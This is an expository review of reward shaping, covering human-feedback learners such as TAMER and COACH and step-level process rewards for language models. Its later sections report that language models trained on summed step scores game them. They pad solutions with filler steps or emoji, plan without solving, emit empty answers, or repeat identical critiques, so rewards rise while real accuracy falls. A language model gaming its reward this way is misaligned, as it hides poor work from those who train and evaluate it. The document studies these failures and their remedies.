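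If she treats his praise as information, she learns nothing from his silence and the estimate stays at 1. She may then keep sharing long enough to discover that it brings her friends. If she never finds any benefit, she will eventually value sharing less, but because of her own experience and not because the praise stopped. Ho and colleagues also describe what they call reward update, a more lasting change in which she adopts her father's view that sharing is good in itself.

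Value feedback also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions it hasn't tried. For example, a mother punishes her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. A child who takes the punishment as information can infer that the rest of the plan, climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife, is bad too, while a child who only tries to avoid punishment learns just not to climb onto the chair.

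The evidence that people learn this way is mostly indirect. Children keep up many behaviours long after the praise ends, and they copy an adult's action differently when the adult signals an intention to teach. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with rewards and punishments. In the methods below, machines use a much simpler version of value feedback. They treat it as a judgment of single actions and do not try to infer the teacher's plans.

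### Predicting the teacher's reward

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, the best-known method, which was designed for people with no programming skills. The learner builds a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much reward the teacher would give for action a in state s. After each response from the teacher, it adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

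A TAMER learner ignores future rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. It can do this because the teacher has already considered the consequences of each action. For example, a teacher praises the first step towards a distant house because the house lies that way, so the learner does not have to trace the value back from the goal. The method works as long as the best action in each state has the highest predicted reward. If a teacher gives 1 for a step right and 0.5 for a step left, a learner that maximises total reward can collect both by walking back and forth, but a TAMER learner compares the two rewards and goes right.

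The model doesn't change when the teacher gives no response, since the teacher may be either distracted or satisfied. When responses do come, they arrive late. In the Mountain Car task, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each response over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, their learners cleared an average of 66 lines, while the best comparable method that learned without a teacher cleared 5. Methods that searched through thousands of games did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further. In Mountain Car, learners trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned Sarsa learner over the first five episodes, after which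 Sarsa did about as well. The teachers therefore greatly reduced the early practice needed, but their judgment limited how good the learner could become.

### Counting labels of right and wrong

Griffith and colleagues proposed a method called policy shaping in 2013. It discards the size of the reward and treats each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", that may be mistaken. If C is the probability that a label is correct, and d is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

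Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. The action-signalling learner in the dog-training experiments works on the same principle.

Policy shaping can also use a task reward. The learner calculates one set of action probabilities from its own experience and another from the labels, multiplies them, and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the probability of a step right is 40% based on experience and 80% based on the labels, the products are 0.32 for right and 0.12 for left, so the learner goes right 73% of the time. The teacher's response never enters the reward, so it can't create a loop. The labels can still outweigh the task reward, because their influence grows as they accumulate. A teacher who wrongly believes that the side passage is blocked could keep the learner out of it for a long time.

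### Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same response throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. In the first two attempts, some participants' dogs walked straight across the green squares, some avoided them by a long detour, and some took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the long detour. The table shows participants' responses to the first step of the third attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

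| What the dog did before | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the long detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a step from a given square with praise if the dog had improved, and to punish the same step from the same square if it had not. A fixed table of rewards for states and actions cannot represent this.

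MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy. Suppose the green route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. If a dog nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 2, so the detour has an advantage of 4. If it nearly always takes the shortest route, V is about 10 and the detour's advantage is −4. The advantage of a good action also shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, which matches the way many teachers phase out praise.

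The experiment supports the change of sign better than it supports the exact formula. A dog that takes the detour every time has an advantage of zero for doing so again, yet the teachers who saw this dog gave the harshest average response, though it did not differ reliably from the response to the dog that had got worse. These teachers may have been punishing the dog for repeating a mistake, which an advantage doesn't measure.

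Their learning method, COACH, uses the response f directly to change the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and the update is the same as in REINFORCE, with the teacher's response in place of the return. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Most algorithms of this type have to learn a critic that estimates the advantage, but COACH uses the teacher's feedback as that estimate.

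COACH also tolerates a teacher who is generous to every action. If the teacher adds the same amount to every response, learning becomes noisier but the average update stays the same, just as shaping leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged.

TAMER can unlearn a good behaviour when the teacher's praise for it fades. Suppose the teacher gave 0.5 for a passable detour early in training and 1 for the best route. If praise for the best route later shrinks to 0.3, the predicted reward for that route falls below 0.5 and the learner returns to the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of this on a robot. They also trained the robot in five behaviours with COACH, although the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera data that the teacher couldn't see.

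Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn the wrong behaviour when a teacher gives ordinary task rewards, because COACH leaves out the discount factor. Their variant, E-COACH, restores the discounting and gives earlier actions full credit for later feedback. They proved that E-COACH converges whether a consistent teacher gives task rewards, advantages, or 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones.

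The last of these results assumes an endless series of moves. With that much credit for later feedback, E-COACH maximises the discounted total of the teacher's responses, and the proof adds up the 1s over that series. If the task instead stops at the goal and γ = 0.99, pacing forever collects more than walking there. The same loop appeared when the dog got a biscuit for every step forward, and it returns here because the method is again adding up the feedback.

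### User studies of how far ahead to look

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier systems trained by people all discounted future rewards unusually heavily. Designers who write rewards as code rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7, and Thomaz and Breazeal's robot used 0.75. Another system used 0.99, but it made 200 decisions a second, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value.

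They suspected that this short-sightedness protected the learners from generous teachers. In data from their earlier Tetris and Mountain Car studies, 45 of 46 teachers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave more reward than punishment even though their learners could not clear ten lines a game.

Knox and Stone first reused the reward models from 19 Mountain Car teachers, training a new learner on each model with different discount factors. All 19 learners did as badly as possible with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99, because circling earned them more predicted reward than reaching the top of the hill.

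Those teachers had originally trained short-sighted learners and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. In the next experiment, 42 people each trained a robot live, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each person had one key for reward and one for punishment, and the robot replanned its route many times between moves using the latest model of that person's rewards.

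Learners succeeded less often as the discount factor γ rose. Those with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop had a positive total reward.

The teachers did adapt. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most of them punished more than they rewarded, and one participant in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key worked. In the dog-training experiments, by contrast, rewards for right steps hardly fell. But the teachers often didn't adapt enough, since half of those who mostly punished still created a loop with a positive total reward.

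Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task. The robot therefore no longer gave up future praise by reaching the goal. In a test with 107 people, success was now high for every γ below 1, with no reliable differences among these values.

Giving more weight to future rewards also helped the robots adapt to a change in their surroundings. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route near the goal for robots that had already learned the task. Of those with γ = 0.99, 9 out of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. The robots with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned which move to make in each square.

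This success depended on a planner that could update every square about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a large task. When the researchers used a planner that concentrated on nearby squares, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Their explanation is that praise made the familiar squares look valuable, while distant squares kept their initial value of zero, so the robot stayed close to where it had already been.

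Teachers can solve the problem by only punishing if the goal is the task's only ending, because the learner then hurries to reach it and stop the punishment. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. A learner that receives only punishment does best by falling into the pit, so the teacher again has to distinguish between moves. The version that continued after the goal still gave the best results, though each group had only 14 to 16 people.

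### The optimal advantage and the surplus in praise

Potential-based shaping explains these results. With V∗, the ideal potential, the average shaped reward for an action equals its advantage under the optimal policy:

A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s)]

A teacher whose feedback always equaled A∗ would therefore be giving the task reward with perfect shaping, and even a learner that added up this feedback would find the best policy.

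But V∗(s) is the largest of the values Q∗(s, a), so A∗ is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Such a teacher would not praise even the best action, and would punish any worse one in proportion to the value lost.

People give positive rewards for right actions. The simplest description of these rewards is A∗ plus a surplus c. The table shows the effect of this surplus in the corridor with γ = 1.

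| Feedback | Step right | Step left | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A∗ | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A∗ + 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A∗ + 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second row represents a teacher who says "right" and "wrong" with equal force. The third represents a teacher who praises progress but ignores retreat, which creates a positive reward cycle.

With γ = 1, the values V∗ cancel around any loop of n moves, so the feedback adds up to the loop's task return plus nc. In the corridor, each wasted move has a task reward of −1, so the total feedback for a loop is positive when c is above 1.

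The surplus changes the ranking of policies only because they differ in how many moves they make. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, it adds 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 to the return of a policy that never finishes, but only 7.9 to that of the direct walk. If the task continues after the goal, the surplus adds 200 to every policy's return and the ranking stays the same, which is why Knox and Stone's second version worked. With γ = 0, the learner compares actions within one state, and the surplus doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every action. It cancels out of COACH's average update for the same reason.

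A program could also remove the surplus by subtracting the highest predicted feedback in each state from the prediction for every action. The third row of the table would then match the first. This requires good predictions for the best action in every state, including those where the teacher has given little feedback. Real feedback is also less regular than A∗ + c, since the surplus may vary between states and over time.

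### When the reward comes from people's choices

People can also judge behaviour by comparing short clips of it. The standard method assumes that each clip has a total reward, and that the probability of choosing the first clip is

σ(Σ r̂ in the first clip − Σ r̂ in the second clip)

where r̂ is the learned reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. The method adjusts r̂ until it fits the choices, then trains a learner to maximise it.

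People may not be judging total reward, however. In one clip from the corridor, the learner walks from position 1 to position 3. In another, it starts at position 4, steps back to 3 and returns. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would surely prefer the first. In 2022, Knox and another group of colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour from the same starting point. When outcomes are predictable and γ = 1, the regret of a clip from s₀ to sₙ is

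V∗(s₀) − (sum of rewards + V∗(sₙ)) = −(sum of A∗ over the clip)

because the intermediate values cancel as they do for a potential. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 2 for the second. They found that this model predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

If people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by total reward, the learned r̂ is an estimate of A∗. Knox and colleagues examined this mistake in a later paper and concluded that it does little harm if the designer avoids one pitfall. In that case r̂ is a heavily shaped reward with the correct optimal policy, though picking the action with the highest r̂ in each state would be simpler.

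When a reward function r̂ is learned from people's choices between clips that always have the same length, adding a constant to every r̂ changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so the choices can't determine that constant. A learner that maximises r̂ will avoid ending the episode if the constant is too high, and will end it as soon as it can, whether or not it has completed the task, if the constant is too low.

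In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a worse case. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and that the program learns a reward for each state. If each clip is a single move and both clips in a pair start from the same state, the learned reward equals V∗ plus a constant. States that are only a means to the goal then have a learned reward almost as high as the goal's.

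The example has three states, which we can call a waiting room, a stepping stone and a goal. Each attempt to leave the waiting room has a small chance of taking the learner to the stepping stone. From there, the learner can stay or move to the goal, and the move after that leads back to the waiting room. The table uses a goal reward of 20 and a one-in-fifteen chance of leaving the waiting room on each attempt.

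| | True reward | Learned reward (V∗, up to a constant) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting room | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |
| Average per step, going round | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Average per step, staying on the stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |

A learner that maximises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever, which gives the lowest average true reward of any policy. A much smaller error can have the same effect. If leaving the waiting room takes 50 attempts on average, a learned reward of 1 for the stepping stone is enough to keep the learner there, even when the other two rewards are correct.

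This task never ends, so Knox and Stone's remedy doesn't help. It removes a surplus that is the same everywhere, but here the surplus is large on the stepping stone and small in the waiting room. The learned reward lacks the subtraction that defines a potential difference. If the learner gained V∗ on arriving in a state and lost it on leaving, each further step on the stepping stone would earn −1 + 16.8 − 16.8 = −1, as it should. The dog trainers who praised every step onto the path left out the same subtraction. Whether mistaking value for reward is harmless therefore depends on whether the learned reward describes moves, and so can subtract the value of the state left behind, or describes only where the learner is.

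Marklund and colleagues proved these results for their three-state example. They expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a valuable intermediate state is easy to stay in. They don't expect real learned rewards to be an exact blend of reward and value. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value, which still misleads the learner in their example.

### What the teacher has to supply

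A learner that considers only immediate feedback needs a judgment for every kind of choice it will face. A TAMER learner praised only at the goal learns only about the last move. Its model can apply a judgment to similar states, which helped in Tetris, but the teacher still has to give feedback on choices in unfamiliar states. Knox and Stone describe this as forcing the teacher to micromanage. A far-sighted learner could in principle work out the whole route from a single reward at the goal, but generous praise can teach it the wrong behavior.

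All these methods also need an accurate model of how the teacher responds, including the delay before feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH to neural networks, allowed just over one second for the teacher's reaction, while the original COACH allowed 0.2 seconds. If the delay is set wrong, praise for a right turn is credited to an action before or after it.

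The account must also cover what a person's response means. Feedback from the dog trainers who praised any step onto the path would not show TAMER, policy shaping or COACH which way to go.

Silence is even harder to interpret. TAMER, policy shaping and COACH all ignore it, but teachers can use it consistently. Suppose one teacher praises 80% of right moves and punishes 20% of wrong ones. This teacher is silent after 20% of right moves and 80% of wrong ones, so silence multiplies the odds that a move was wrong by four. If a teacher instead punishes 80% of wrong moves and praises 20% of right ones, silence multiplies the odds that a move was right by four. SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues, estimates these habits during training. A program that assumes the first habit when the teacher has the second will treat silence after a right move as evidence that the move was wrong, and it will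 make this mistake more often as the learner improves.

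## Rewards for intermediate steps in training language models

Training language models to solve mathematics problems tests shaping on a large scale. The model writes its solution in steps, and a program can often check the final answer. Researchers call a reward for the final result an outcome reward and a reward for each step a process reward. The outcome reward is the task reward R, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the process rewards are candidates for the shaping reward F. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and an action is the next step. The same description applies to writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

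### How steps get their labels

Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a network trained to score steps. In 2023, Lightman and co-authors trained one on human judgments of whether each step in a solution was correct. Researchers still use the dataset of these judgments, PRM800K, for example in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025).

Human labels are expensive, so other researchers generate labels automatically. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a language model completed each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This test is lenient, since a mistake that the model recovers from one time in five still has an 83% chance of being labeled correct. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan,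 Cong and colleagues, 2026), a model labels the steps and predicts whether the final answer is right, and it is rewarded only for that prediction. This method needs neither human labels nor repeated completions, and it works to the extent that checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome.

When people label the steps of a solution, they judge the step just taken. Automatic labels are estimates of how promising the solution is so far, which makes them a natural choice of potential function. It is not safe to use the sum of either kind of label across steps as the reward.

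### Why adding up scores pays for extra steps

Suppose a scoring model estimates the chance of a right answer as 0.4 at the start and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after the first three steps. The fourth step states the answer. Before the answer, the language model could write ten filler steps that repeat earlier results, and the score would stay at 0.9.

| Solution | Raw scores plus answer check | Changes in score plus answer check |
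|---|---|---|
| Short, right answer | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Ten filler steps, right answer | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| Ten filler steps, wrong answer | 11.1 | −0.4 |

If each step is rewarded with its raw score, a padded wrong answer earns far more than a short right one. If each step is rewarded with the change in score, and the finished solution has a potential of zero, the four steps earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.9, and filler earns nothing. The changes add up to −0.4, the negative of the starting score, whatever the language model writes, so a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one.

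When a language model pads a solution, the text only grows and the model never returns to an earlier state, so padding isn't strictly a loop. Only one sequence of steps leads to each text. Any step rewards that depend only on the text so far are therefore differences of a potential (with γ = 1), which is the sum of the rewards up to that point. Policy invariance also requires the final potential to be the same for every ending. The raw scores don't meet this condition, because their potential finishes at 2.1 for the short solution and 11.1 for the padded ones.

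*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also uses a potential whose final value varies between responses. Its shaping rewards are the changes in a score for the quality of the reasoning, and they add up to the score of the finished response. The paper presents this as preserving the optimal policy, but a bonus that differs between finished responses can change which response is best.

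Gao and colleagues observed padding in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| Answer check and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Answer check and "Delta" scores | 30.7% |
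| Answer check, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell later. In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then steps that were just a single word or an emoji. Its total reward was 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

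Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Ordinary steps then earn nothing, and poor steps receive a negative reward. The effect is similar to removing the excess praise from a generous teacher's feedback.

Delta gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score, which is the reverse of a potential difference. In the example above, the first three steps receive −0.2, −0.2 and 0.9, and the answer step receives only the reward from the check. From any step onwards, Delta's rewards add up to that step's own score, so later padding can't increase the sum. Like TAMER, Delta credits a judgment only to the action it describes. It doesn't guarantee policy invariance, because the total still includes the first step's score.

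Both repairs prevented the collapse but did little to improve accuracy. Across six models, using them together changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with using the answer check alone.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.7, each of the first three has a return of −0.3 and the last has a return of 0. Adding filler steps can't raise the minimum, so this method doesn't reward padding.

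They trained their scoring model on PRM800K and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 problems. With the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update. Steps that planned a solution scored higher than steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for much longer. The table shows the average accuracy of each model's best saved version on five benchmarks.

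| Language model | Before training | Answer checks only | Minimum step score only | Minimum step score, with answer checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks and reached the same accuracy with only about 30% as many updates. Combining the two did best, but the largest gain, five points over answer checks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends almost entirely on one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks, that model's average gain was 0.6 points. The other two models' gains were spread more widely across the benchmarks.

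Training on step scores alone eventually failed, even when the reward was based on their minimum. Around update 270, the language model began giving empty answers or writing things like "Thank you." The scoring model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores before it could take into account that nothing followed. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

### Rewarding progress

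Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) started from potential functions in *Rewarding Progress*. They reward a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer, which they measure by having a second policy, the "prover", finish the solution. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time when it starts before a step and 50% of the time when it starts after it, the step earns 0.2, its advantage under the prover policy.

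The prover has to differ from the model in training. The training method already computes the model's own advantages from the outcome, so adding them provides no new information. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed from almost anywhere and few steps change its chances. A very weak prover has the same problem because it fails from almost everywhere. In the training experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover for both a model of its own size and one with 9 billion.

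With these rewards, both models' final accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone. They also reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier attempts to add automatic step scores had raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

The changes in the prover's chance of success telescope too. From any point in the solution, they add up to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at that point. Adding them together would therefore just give the outcome reward more weight, and a method that learns from whole returns would gain little. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own change, which gives the learner new information but loses policy invariance. For the smaller model, they multiplied the prover's advantage by 5. A step that raises the model's own chance of success by 0.1 but lowers the prover's by 0.05 then counts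 as 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so training discourages it.

Later work has been cautious about the guarantee of policy invariance. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, uses a difference of potentials as a reward. Because its training procedure rescales rewards within groups of answers, it treats the theorem only as an argument for the form of the reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses potentials only as a model of what a good step reward should look like, because the true values are unknown.

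### Mixed results since then

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes the same fault in a video-editing agent that received step rewards from an automated judge. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a result. Fading the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline, but the average score on three types of task was then only slightly higher than with outcome rewards alone (0.568 compared with 0.559).

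Better scoring models may help more. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer without step labels or correct answers, using a language model's own estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. Language models still exploited this scorer, but less often and less severely than one trained on correct labels. One small model trained with this scorer was 4 points more accurate than when trained with answer checks. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a similar gain, from 38% to 41.1% across three mathematics benchmarks.

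*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many kinds of process reward on models of three sizes and found none that worked. A step reward that suited linear algebra could be quite different from one that suited logical inference.

Adding rewards for intermediate steps may also improve on outcome rewards less than expected. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that some of these answers begin with identical text. The average reward of those answers acts as a score for their shared opening, even though nobody has labelled any steps.

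These experiments give strong evidence against adding up raw step scores. The evidence that a better design raises final accuracy is weaker, with gains ranging from zero to about 7 points.

### Spreading one score over an answer

Many conversations have no step labels and no correct answer to check. A reward model trained on people's choices gives one score to the whole response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the response's tokens (words or parts of words) in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculation. If a response scores 2 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive rewards of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

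Chan and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Their potential for a partial response is

Φ = final score × sum of the attention weights so far

The reward for each word is the change in this quantity. But the final score and the weights depend on words that the language model hasn't written yet, so Φ isn't a function of the current state. Φ also ends at the final score instead of zero.

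With γ = 1, the rewards for each response add up to its original score, or to twice that score if the program also keeps the reward at the end, so the ranking of whole responses stays the same. The method redistributes the reward, and it is equivalent to potential-based shaping only in the limited sense that it preserves this ranking.

The difference matters partway through a response. Suppose the language model has written one word and can finish in two ways. The first has a final score of 2 and a weight of 0.6 on the opening word, which leaves 0.8 for the remaining words. The second has a final score of 1.5 and a weight of 0.1 on the opening word, which leaves 1.35. A learner that considers only future rewards prefers the second ending, although the first has the higher score. This can't happen with a true potential, because later words can't change the reward for an earlier one.

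Chan and colleagues compared three ways of giving the same total reward. The table shows average scores during training, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In the dialogue task, spreading the reward evenly across the words gave most of the benefit, so the timing of the rewards mattered more than how they were divided among the words. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's responses to the standard model's 69% of the time.

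Attention is a rough guide to which words deserve credit. *SCAR* (2025) proposes using Shapley values instead, which come from game theory and divide a total according to what each part contributes. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a reward model so that its output after every word predicts the final score. This prediction depends only on the text so far, so it can serve as a true potential.

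Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The attention method scored 24.7, and a much larger model trained with step labels scored 78.3. Nikulkov also used the new model as PPO's critic, which reduced peak memory by 27% with no loss of quality. In this setup the potential supplies the value estimates directly, so it doesn't need to be added to the reward.

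### Another meaning of "reward shaping"

Some papers on language models use "reward shaping" to mean rescaling a reward model's score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method that aims to stabilise training by subtracting the score of a reference response and passing the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The survey notes that this use of the term differs from the general one.

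Rescaling adds no reward for intermediate progress, and the theorem about potentials doesn't apply to it. Rescaling preserves the ranking of individual responses but can change which policy is best. Suppose the reference scores 1, one policy always scores 3, and another scores 1 or 9 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average before rescaling (5 compared with 3), but the first has the higher average afterward (0.88 compared with 0.75).

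### When a program can check the answer

The first assumption, that the main goal is known, seems safest in mathematics and code. Even there, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) notes, a check of the final answer can't distinguish a derivation from a guess that the model then verifies. The paper conjectures that training on final answers encourages guessing, but doesn't test this. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

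Using raw scores as rewards violates the assumption that shaping rewards are differences in potential. Estimates of success satisfy it if the program rewards each step with the change in the estimate and gives every finished solution a potential of zero. Methods that clip these changes, or credit each step only with its own change and not with later ones, lose the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if they work well.

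Whether step rewards should leave the best policy unchanged depends on what the user wants. Setlur and colleagues treat these rewards as a means to the right answer, and argue that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find it. On that view, a person's labels only help the model reach a known goal, so policy invariance is desirable. But when a student wants a valid derivation, the labels are part of the goal, and the rewards should be able to change which policy is best.

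A partial compromise is to limit the effect of step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that scoring models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. It therefore centres the wrong solutions' scores so that they rank these solutions against one another without favouring them as a group.

### When only people can judge

For an essay or a piece of advice, R has to be the reward model's score. Neither shaping nor redistribution corrects that score, so any preference for flattery remains. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could worsen overfitting to the reward model, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

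Nikulkov's predictions show that a potential function doesn't require step labels. But the final score has to remain as a reward, because differences in potential alone make every policy equally good.

People's comments on the steps can supply more detail, but a learner can exploit those too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge responses and rewarded it for writing critiques similar to human ones. An early version of the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. With a better measure of similarity, it learned to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Without a separate outcome reward, the model would have appeared to be improving.
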